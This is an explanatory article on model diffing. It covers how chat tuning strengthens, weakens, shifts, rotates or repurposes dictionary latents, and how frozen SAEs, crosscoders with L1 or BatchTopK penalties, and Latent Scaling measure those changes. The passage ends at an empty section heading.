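# How chat tuning changes the features a language model already has: strengthened, weakened, repurposed and rotated dictionary latents

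## Latents, dictionaries and the ways a shared latent can change

A chat model is a language model that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Developers make one by further training a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of a text. Asked for help building a weapon, a base model may continue the text in some plausible way, while the chat model usually refuses. Model diffing is the branch of interpretability research that looks for the changes inside the network that cause such differences in behaviour. A common view is that further training mostly shifts and repurposes what the base model already has, though Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence as inconclusive in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

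This further training, called chat tuning, usually runs in stages. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate example conversations, formatted with a template that marks who is speaking. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards answers that a judge rates higher, and many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment. The page for the open model *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists a separate checkpoint for each stage, so researchers can compare any of them with the base model.

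Comparing a model before and after chat tuning requires a unit small enough to follow from one version to the other. Much of the recent work uses latents, which are entries in a learned dictionary of directions.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is an activation.

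The individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret, because each one tends to take high values in many unrelated contexts and each concept tends to be spread over many coordinates. The usual explanation is superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap only slightly, and few concepts are present at any one token. As Minder and colleagues note, dictionary methods assume that concepts correspond to directions (or small subspaces) and that each concept is rarely active. If these assumptions hold, it should be possible to find many more directions than the activation has coordinates, and to write each activation as a sum of a few of them.

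A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, who trained SAEs on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, write it as two functions:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The first function, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies σ, which sets most of the results to zero and leaves the rest positive. This gives each latent one number, its firing value. The second function, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as x̂, which should be close to x. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, by that latent's firing value, then sums the products and adds another constant vector.

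Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the latents that fire, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Earlier SAEs instead penalised the sum of the firing values (an L1 penalty). A third kind, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and zeroes the others. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents, of which at most 100 fire on a given token.

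This loss doesn't depend on what a latent means, so researchers work that out after training by reading the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. Some latents are much easier to label than others. This is why McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and keep "features" for the concepts the model supposedly represents. A dictionary can miss a concept, or split it among several latents, without any difference in the model.

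The rest of the definitions use an invented example with made-up numbers. In it, a base model's dictionary has a latent that fires on text that declines a request, and activations have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The latent's decoder direction is (1, 0), so when it fires at 2, it adds (2, 0) to the rebuilt activation.

### What can change about a latent

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a latent as a function h(x), which gives its firing value on each input, paired with a direction d. They prove that a match on one part does not guarantee a match on the other, even when the dictionaries rebuild every activation without error. Two latents can have the same direction but never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together in a fixed proportion.

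Their account of causal similarity brings in a third ingredient, the rest of the network. If one removes a latent's contribution from an activation, the model's output changes by approximately

−h(x) J(x) d

where J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix recording how the output responds to a small push in each direction. The approximation is good when the contribution is small. Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries for a single model, so J is the same on both sides of their comparison. Between a base model and its chat version J can differ too, because chat tuning also alters the later layers. All three factors are therefore open to change, and the five kinds of change below are changes in one or another of them.

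A shared latent can change in the size of h, its firing value. We can measure this by running both models over a fixed set of passages in which somebody declines a request. If the invented latent's mean firing value is 2 in the base model and 6 in the chat model, it is a strengthened latent, because on average it now adds (6, 0) instead of (2, 0). If the mean falls from 6 to 1, it is a weakened latent. Strictly, we should compare the firing value multiplied by the length of the decoder direction (the decoder norm), since doubling every firing value and halving the direction's length would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Suvorikova and colleagues remove this ambiguity by rescaling every direction to length 1 before they compare anything.

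A context shift is a change in which inputs make the latent fire. Suppose that in the base model the latent fires at 2 on stories in which a character refuses something and at 0 on harmful requests from a user, and that in the chat model these values are swapped. Over an equal mix of the two kinds of text, the overall mean is 1 in both models and doesn't reveal the change. A mean over ordinary text can also rise either because the latent fires more strongly in its old contexts or because it fires in new ones, and distinguishing these requires breaking the mean down by context. Galichin and colleagues report a similar, real case in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, where latents from the base model's dictionary come to fire on harmful instructions.

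Rotation is a change in the latent's direction, d. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the old and new directions divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means no rotation, 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and a negative value means they point partly opposite ways. Suppose d turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so a value of 0.6 still indicates that the old and new directions are related.

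In the last kind, changed use, the latent fires on the same passages, at the same strength and along the same direction, (1, 0), in both models, but J differs. In the base model, the later layers might turn the latent's contribution into a prediction that a character in the story will say no, and in the chat model into an apology to the user. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found something similar in a reasoning fine-tune. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained to reason at length, and computed a direction from the base model's activations. Adding that direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, that is, break off and try another approach, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The direction was a difference between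 average activations and did not come from a dictionary, but the same kind of test can be applied to a dictionary latent.

Both papers have "repurposes" in their titles, but the word refers mainly to a context shift for Galichin and colleagues and to changed use for Ward and colleagues. These are different findings and need different evidence.

Papers also tend to conflate rotation with changed use. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues interpret shared latents with poorly aligned directions as the same features "used differently" by the two models. That may often be true, but rotation alone doesn't show that a feature is used differently. If chat tuning applied one rotation R to all the activations at a layer, and the later layers adjusted to undo it, the direction d would become Rd and the Jacobian J would become JRᵀ. Since JRᵀRd = Jd, every latent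 would have rotated without changing the output. Suvorikova and colleagues make the related point that, within a single model, two perpendicular directions can have identical effects on the output if J maps them to the same vector.

### Three ways to follow a latent into another model

Pairing up similar latents from two dictionaries, one trained on the base model and the other on the chat model, would show many differences unrelated to chat tuning. One reason is that SAE training is unstable. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a measurement by Paulo and Belrose in which dictionaries trained on identical data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Another reason is splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues work out an idealised case in which one dictionary has a single latent for a concept and the other has several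 with the same direction, each covering some of the inputs. A latent that covers a quarter of the original's energy (its mean squared firing) has a firing similarity with it of only 0.5, although the model has not changed. To avoid these problems, researchers build the link between the two models into the dictionary. They have three main ways of doing this, each with its own definition of "the same" latent.

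#### A frozen dictionary

The simplest way to get shared latents is to train an SAE on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model. The encoder and decoder directions are then the same for both models, so a latent counts as the same one in each, and only its firing values can differ. Any difference in firing on the same text must come from the models. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which uses this technique to limit how far a model drifts during later training, describes the frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system.

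A dictionary from the base model can reveal changes that cosine similarity between activations misses. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after supervised fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, while the firing values of the base model's dictionary latents diverged significantly.

Its weakness is that the chat model may not fit the old coordinates. Suppose the invented latent has rotated to (0.6, 0.8) in the chat model and is present there at strength 2, so it contributes (1.2, 1.6). If the frozen encoder measures how far the activation extends along (1, 0), it will give 1.2, and the latent will look weakened when it has rotated. The leftover (0, 1.6) ends up in other latents or in the reconstruction error, so a clear rise in that error is a sign that the firing values may be misleading. The severity of the problem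 depends on the pair of models. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries from the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well on the chat versions, apart from a small fraction of activations with extreme norms. The dictionary did not transfer well for the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart.

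#### A crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that learns from both models at once. For each token, the crosscoder's encoder takes in the base activation and the chat activation together and produces a single set of firing values:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc^base a^base(x) + W_enc^chat a^chat(x) + b_enc)

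ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent j then has two decoder directions, one for each model:

â^base(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ^base + b^base

â^chat(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ^chat + b^chat

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty. A crosscoder latent counts as the same in both models because it fires on the same inputs, whatever direction it has in each. Lindsey and colleagues, discussing layers within one model, contrast this criterion with earlier work that treated a feature as the same if its direction stayed the same from layer to layer.

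The crosscoder gives each latent one firing value for both models, so it can represent differences between them only through the latent's decoder directions and their norms. If the refusal latent is three times as strong in the chat model as in the base model on every passage, the crosscoder can represent this with a base norm of 1 and a chat norm of 3. Researchers usually combine the two norms into one score, the relative norm difference. If the factor varies from passage to passage, the fixed norms can only approximate it. Rotation is easy to detect by comparing the two decoder directions.

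A crosscoder cannot represent a context shift in a single latent. The invented latent fires on stories in the base model and on harmful requests in the chat model, so no single firing value fits both. A crosscoder can instead learn two latents, one for the stories with almost no norm in the chat model, and one for the harmful requests with almost no norm in the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed this in a toy model with synthetic activations. When they made the same underlying latents fire at different times in the two artificial models, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive to one model or the other, in about equal numbers. They had in mind a refusal feature that gains extra context from the user's prompt during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of their crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, which could not separate truly new latents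 from old ones whose firing had shifted. A chat-only latent may therefore be an old concept in a new context, so counting all such latents as inventions of chat tuning will probably overestimate how many are new.

#### A fine-tuned dictionary

The third approach takes the base model's SAE and continues training it on activations from the chat model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Each latent keeps its index, so one can compare the direction and firing of latent 4,017, say, before and after the further training. Both can change, but it counts as the same latent because the new version was trained from the old one. Bricken and colleagues also introduce the new data and the new model in separate steps, giving four stages in all, to distinguish their effects.

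Fine-tuning an existing dictionary takes much less data than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral 7B dictionary to the chat model with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train one from scratch, and the quality was comparable. McDougall and colleagues made the Gemma 3 chat dictionaries the same way, partly so that people could compare them directly with the base ones.

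A latent's descent from a base latent only loosely links the two. Further training moves a dictionary's directions even if the language model has not changed. The data release *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this movement by retraining a base dictionary on the unchanged base model. A latent may also keep its index but lose its concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models through successive rounds of training on their own output and fine-tuned the original SAEs to keep up. For a model from the Pythia family, reconstruction largely recovered. The performance of simple classifiers that used only the few most informative latents did not recover, although classifiers with access to all the latents showed no such loss. The information was still in the dictionary but apparently no longer concentrated in so few latents.

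The table shows how each of the five changes would appear in the three set-ups.

| Change | Frozen dictionary | Crosscoder | Fine-tuned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Yes: higher firing values | Yes: larger decoder norm in the chat model | Yes: higher firing values, with decoder norms held equal |
| Weakened | Yes: lower firing values, though rotation can look the same | Yes: smaller decoder norm in the chat model | Yes: lower firing values, with decoder norms held equal |
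| Context shift | Yes: fires on different texts | No: may appear as a base-only and a chat-only latent | Yes: the same index fires on different texts |
| Rotation | No: appears as altered firing or reconstruction error | Yes: cosine between the two decoder directions | Yes: cosine between old and new direction, after allowing for retraining |
| Changed use | No | No | No |

None of the three detects changed use, because a dictionary describes activations at the layer where it was trained and this change happens in later layers. To detect it, researchers have to add the same direction to both models at the same strength, or remove it from both, and compare the outputs. The comparison is harder to interpret if the latent has rotated. The base model's direction then no longer represents that concept in the chat model, so a weak response to adding it could mean either that the later layers have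 changed or that the added direction was wrong.

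## When a latent counts as present in both models

The changes defined above happen to latents that both models share, so any count of strengthened or rotated latents depends on the test for sharing. One of the two main tests compares a latent's two decoder norms in a crosscoder, and the other checks whether a dictionary trained on the base model can rebuild the chat model's activations. Both suggest that the models share a large number of latents. The exact number is less certain, partly because early crosscoders made many latents look exclusive to the chat model when the base model had them too.

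### Comparing decoder norms

If the base model has no use for a crosscoder latent, the latent's base norm should be close to zero, since any length there would only add error to the rebuilt base activation. Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ (1 + (c − b) / max(b, c))

Here b is the latent's base norm and c its chat norm. The score is 0 if the chat norm is zero, 0.5 if the norms are equal and 1 if the base norm is zero. Minder and colleagues label latents that score 0 to 0.1 as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and 0.9 to 1 as chat-only.

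When the chat norm is larger, the formula reduces to 1 − b/(2c). A score of 0.6 means that b is 80% of c, so the shared band includes only latents whose norms are within 20% of each other. A score of 0.9 means that b is 20% of c, so a latent five times as strong in the chat model as in the base model falls in the chat-only band, even though the base model clearly has it.

| Chat norm ÷ base norm | Score | Band |
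|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | shared |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | edge of shared |
| 2 | 0.75 | none |
| 3 | 0.83 | none |
| 5 | 0.90 | edge of chat-only |
| 10 | 0.95 | chat-only |

This is a problem for anyone studying strengthened latents. The invented refusal latent, with a base norm of 1 and a chat norm of 3, has no label, and if chat tuning had strengthened it a little more, it would look like a new latent. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using the L1 penalty. They counted 53,569 shared, 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents, which leaves 15,546 (21%) unlabelled. Some of these, though probably not most, may be dead latents, which never fire and made up about 8% of the dictionary.

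The score also depends on the scale of the activations. Gemma's chat activations are longer than its base activations, and Minder and colleagues note that this shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards. If every chat activation were 30% longer, a latent that had not otherwise changed would score 0.62 and fall outside the shared band. One remedy is to rescale the activations before training so that both models contribute equally, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does for pairs of unrelated models. However, this would also remove any general strengthening from the norms.

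Papers also use different formulas. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides the base norm by the sum of the two norms, so 0 means chat-only and 1 means base-only. A latent whose norm is five times as large in the chat model scores 0.17 with this formula, but would score 0.1 with Minder's if that scale were reversed to match. A cut-off from one paper therefore has to be converted before it can be used with another paper's formula.

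The idea that latents fall into three clean groups goes back to Lindsey and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Their histogram of relative norms had three obvious clusters, one at each end and a much larger one in the middle. Each end cluster held between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, at most half a percent of the dictionary. Nearly all the latents in the middle cluster had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models. Most of those at the ends were hard to interpret.

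The same month, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They used 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens, half from the Pile (a large collection of mostly English text) and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations between people and chatbots). They again found the three clusters, with about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents. When Minder and colleagues later applied their own bands to this crosscoder, they counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific latents, with 1,369 latents in no band.

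Even for this one pair of models, these figures probably leave out some chat-only latents. The replication didn't use Gemma's official chat template, because the template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues did use it, and in a later crosscoder of theirs, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the template's marker tokens. A crosscoder trained without those tokens is unlikely to learn such latents. The figures also wrongly include some latents that are present in the base model.

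### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

Both of the 2024 crosscoders used an L1 penalty of this form:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖)

The penalty adds the base norm b and the chat norm c, a deliberate choice. One could instead stack the two directions into a single long vector and penalise its length, √(b² + c²). The pressure on the base norm would be proportional to b/√(b² + c²), which approaches zero as b shrinks. With the sum, the pressure on b stays the same however small b gets, so it can push the norm all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the summed version produces exclusive latents and the stacked version doesn't. The clusters at the two ends of the histogram are therefore at least partly a product of the penalty. Minder and colleagues go further and call the three-way split an artefact of it.

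They describe two ways in which the penalty can produce a false chat-only latent. In Complete Shrinkage, it reduces the base norm to zero even though the base model has the concept. A simple case shows when this happens. Suppose the latent's direction is correct, no other latent overlaps with it and its firing values f are fixed. Its true base norm is b₀, and training has to settle on a norm b. The part of the loss that depends on b is

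(b₀ − b)² E[f²] + λ b E[f]

where E is the average over tokens. The first term is the error from getting the norm wrong, and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = b₀ − λE[f] / (2E[f²])

A norm can't be negative, so whenever b₀ < λE[f] / (2E[f²]), the best choice is b = 0.

Suppose λ is 2.4 and the latent fires at 2 on some tokens and at 0 on the rest. Training then subtracts 0.6 from each norm, however rare those tokens are. If the true norms are 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model, they shrink to 0 and 0.9. The true score is 0.83, which indicates a strengthened latent, but the crosscoder gives 1. The score is also distorted when both norms stay above 0. True norms of 1 and 1.2 score 0.58, inside the shared band, but they shrink to 0.4 and 0.6, which score 0.67. An L1 crosscoder therefore tends to exaggerate any difference in strength,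 especially for latents that contribute little to begin with.

In Latent Decoupling, the chat-only latent's concept is also present in the base model, but other latents reconstruct it there. In the simplest case, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent have the same direction and fire together. If a concept fires at 2 and has a norm of 1 in each model, a single shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. The pair adds 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0), which is also 4, and reconstructs both activations just as well. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the pair.

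Splitting can even free a dictionary entry. Suppose a concept is active in both models in some contexts, only in the chat model in others, and only in the base model in others still. Describing this accurately takes three latents with the same direction, one for each type of context. But two latents can achieve the same loss, one for each model, firing whenever the concept is active in that model. The concept would then be exclusive to the chat model in only some of the texts where the chat-only latent fires.

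Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B in which the chat direction of a chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with the base direction of a base-only latent. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so they may be context shifts, while others overlapped substantially. Since there were 3,176 chat-only latents, these pairs can explain only a small part of the problem. A combination of several base latents can replace a missing one just as well, and comparing directions in pairs won't find it.

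### Measuring presence directly with Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to check which chat-only latents were really specific to the chat model. The method tests for the concept directly in the base model's activations, without using the base norm that the crosscoder learned.

The method takes the latent's firing values f(xᵢ) and its chat direction d, and finds the multiple β that brings them as close as possible to the base activations h^base(xᵢ) over a large number of tokens:

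β^base = argmin_β Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d − h^base(xᵢ)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β^base = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (d · h^base(xᵢ)) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

The same calculation on the chat activations gives β^chat, and ν is the ratio β^base / β^chat. A ν near 0 means the base activations contain almost nothing along d when the latent fires, while a ν near 1 means they contain about as much as the chat activations do. Even a latent that is new in the chat model can score slightly above 0, because its direction overlaps a little with those of other concepts active at the same time.

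Intermediate values of ν are ambiguous. Suppose the latent fires at 1 on ten tokens, d has length 1, and the chat activations extend 6 units along d on every token, so β^chat is 6. If the base activations extend 3 units on every token, β^base is 3 and ν is 0.5. If they extend 6 units on five tokens and 0 on the other five, ν is also 0.5. The latent is strengthened in the first case and has a context shift in the second. Rotation also lowers the ratio. If the base model has the concept at full strength but in a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to d, ν is 0.6, and if that direction is perpendicular to d, ν is 0. A low ν is therefore good evidence that the base model lacks this direction in these contexts, but weaker evidence that it lacks the concept.

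The ratio alone doesn't distinguish Complete Shrinkage from Latent Decoupling, so Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. They compute the error with the latent left out of the reconstruction. A high error ratio points to shrinkage, because the crosscoder didn't reconstruct something the latent could have supplied. A high reconstruction ratio indicates that other latents already reconstruct the concept. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

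Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues class as false. Only 201 were below 0.4, including 13 below 0.2. They also applied Latent Scaling to the smaller crosscoder from the 2024 replication and found even higher error ratios. Many of its 265 chat-only latents appear to be cases of Complete Shrinkage, although a subset was clearly distinct from the shared latents.

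These results also help explain why Lindsey and colleagues couldn't interpret most of their exclusive latents. In an automated test, a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict where the latent would fire. The chat-only latents most affected by the two faults scored worst. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed that competition for space was another reason. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive latent has to fire more often to be worth a place in the dictionary, and it may do so by covering several unrelated concepts. In their comparison of smaller Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The two explanations are compatible. In Minder's L1 crosscoder, the latents that fired most often also tended to have the highest error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

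### The BatchTopK crosscoder

To fix this, Minder and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, this method multiplies every firing value by the sum of the latent's two decoder norms, keeps the nk largest products and sets the rest to zero. An average of k latents then fire on each token, though the number varies between tokens. Since the loss no longer penalizes decoder norm, nothing pushes a small base norm to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared latent into a pair, which the L1 penalty did not, because the pair takes up two of the nk places instead of one.

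They trained both types on the same data with about 100 latents firing per token, and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two of these are not base and chat pairs. The second model is a medical fine-tune of Gemma's chat version in one, and a reasoning model after further reinforcement learning in the other. The table gives the number of latents that scored at least 0.9 and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6.

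| Models compared | L1: second model only | False | BatchTopK: second model only | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

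BatchTopK removes nearly all the false latents for Gemma and most of them for Llama. It also makes the relative norm difference a reasonable guide to whether a latent is present in the base model. With BatchTopK, the relative norm difference had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio, and a patching experiment confirmed that latents with a high relative norm difference account for more of the chat model's behaviour. The same experiment did not show this for the L1 crosscoder.

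I would not read 134 as the number of latents that chat tuning created, however.

In the same crosscoder, 979 latents had ratios below 0.4, and 301 had ratios below 0.2. Many latents that are weak or absent in the base model therefore fall outside the chat-only band. BatchTopK also keeps the bias towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is selected over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive latent is more important to that model. When they selected the top latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from Latent Decoupling.

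The count also depends heavily on the choice of dictionary. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied Latent Scaling to an ordinary dictionary trained on Gemma's chat model alone, and to another trained on the differences between the chat and base activations. Both yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these latents did not fire unusually often. Dumas and colleagues point out that a dictionary trained only on the chat model can easily miss an old latent that the chat model uses in new contexts, because it has a single entry for the old and new uses.

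### Rebuilding chat activations with a base dictionary

The other test of sharing applies a frozen dictionary from the base model, rather than a crosscoder, to the chat model's activations. If chat tuning had replaced many of the base model's directions, the dictionary should reconstruct these activations badly. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation.

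Kissane and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on three small models that are now old. They also replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. For Mistral 7B's chat version, the normal prediction loss on ordinary text was 1.70. It rose to 1.80 with the base dictionary, 1.78 with a dictionary trained on the chat model, and 10.37 when they set the activations to zero. The reconstructions differed more in accuracy, with the base dictionary leaving 39% of the variance unexplained and the chat dictionary 31%. Much of what the base dictionary missed apparently had little effect on predictions for this kind of text.

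These figures exclude activations with extreme norms, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start-of-text token. Including them raised the unexplained share for the base dictionary to 68%.

The base dictionary clearly failed on the first Gemma 2B, even with the extreme activations excluded. Its squared error was 16 times the variance of the chat activations, and it raised the prediction loss from 3.13 to 10.12. A dictionary trained on the chat model raised the loss only to 3.19, so the chat activations were not unusually hard to reconstruct. The gap between the two models' weights was unusually large, which could reflect new concepts in the chat model or a large rotation of old ones, since either could make a frozen dictionary fail.

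Galichin and colleagues ran a broader test on six models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. They trained base dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of web text and similar material, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. To separate the effect of chat text from the effect of chat tuning, they ran the base model on its usual kind of text, then on LMSYS conversations, and then ran the chat model on the same conversations.

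Switching from ordinary text to conversations added about 5 percentage points of unexplained variance, and then switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3. So roughly two thirds of the loss came from the change in text rather than from chat tuning. Many comparisons change both at once, which would make the whole loss look like an effect of the model. The split is approximate because Galichin and colleagues didn't report the unexplained variance for the chat model on ordinary text, where the effect of the model could be different.

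Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models left about 9 points less variance unexplained than the transferred ones. That gap overstates the effect of chat tuning, because the chat dictionaries were also trained on conversations. But they were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, and might have done better with more data.

#### Why Qwen2.5 differs

The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that Qwen's base models were already more like their chat versions because they saw a lot of conversation data in pretraining. This could plausibly explain the small loss between the base and chat models, but it explains the other step less well. The dictionaries were trained on web text, and it isn't obvious why a base model's familiarity with conversations would help such a dictionary rebuild them.

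The measure may be part of the answer. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B. A dictionary can therefore get an excellent score by reconstructing that one direction. Their dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, where most of the interpretable content presumably lies.

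When one direction holds nearly all the variance, almost any loss in transfer would be hidden. Leaving out the first token, as Galichin and colleagues did, barely helps with Qwen2.5 7B, where the dominant direction still holds 99.7% of the variance. If the error in the remaining 0.3% rose by 10 points, the overall error would rise by only 0.03 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, so a real loss would be visible. This explanation is an inference, because Delisle and Tan did not study transfer between base and chat models, and their Qwen result covers only the 7B model. Repeating Galichin and colleagues' comparison with the dominant direction removed would test it.

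#### What successful transfer can miss

Transfer may also depend on depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested, where the two kinds of dictionary affected the model's predictions differently. Galichin and colleagues stopped about three quarters of the way through each model, so they would not have seen a similar change in the last layers.

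*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on transfer, applying a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on GPT-4o's base model to conversations with later versions of the model. This is a reasonable way to follow concepts the base model already had, but a poor way to look for new ones, because a low average error can conceal them. Suppose chat tuning added a direction that accounts for a fifth of the variance on one token in a thousand. A base dictionary that missed it would leave only 0.02 percentage points more variance unexplained, far less than the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues measured.

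## Latents that chat tuning strengthens or weakens

A shared latent is stronger in the chat model if it contributes more to the activations there than in the base model. It can do so in three ways: by firing at higher values on the tokens where it fires at all, by firing on more tokens, or by having a longer decoder direction, so that the same firing value adds more to the activation. Over a fixed set of texts, its average contribution is

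p × m × ‖d‖

where p is the share of tokens on which the latent fires, m is its mean firing value on those tokens and ‖d‖ is its decoder norm. The table gives invented numbers for a latent that becomes three times as strong in each of these ways.

| | Share of tokens (p) | Mean firing when active (m) | Decoder norm | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Higher firing | 10% | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
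| More tokens | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Longer direction | 10% | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The usual measure of strengthening with a frozen dictionary is the activation shift:

Δ = Z(after) − Z(before)

Z is the latent's average firing value over all tokens in the texts, including those where it is zero. It therefore equals p × m, where p is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires and m is its average value on those tokens. Z can rise from 0.2 to 0.6, a shift of 0.4, either because the latent fires more strongly or because it fires on more tokens. If a refusal latent fires more strongly, the chat model might be refusing the same requests more firmly. If it fires on more tokens, the model might be refusing more requests. Reporting p and m separately would distinguish the two cases and needs no extra data.

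The longer direction gives a shift of 0, but this case can't arise with a frozen dictionary because its decoder norm is fixed. If the chat model contains three times as much of the concept, the latent fires more strongly in a frozen dictionary, while in a crosscoder its chat direction is longer.

The shift is also an absolute change, so a latent whose mean goes from 5 to 5.4 has the same shift as one whose mean goes from 0.01 to 0.41, although the first mean grew by 8% and the second became 41 times as large. Lists of the largest shifts therefore tend to include many latents that fire all the time.

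A TopK dictionary keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. If chat tuning strengthens one latent enough to enter this group, the weakest latent in the group drops to zero, even if the activation extends just as far along its direction as before. Some latents may therefore appear weakened only because others were strengthened.

### Longer activations in chat models

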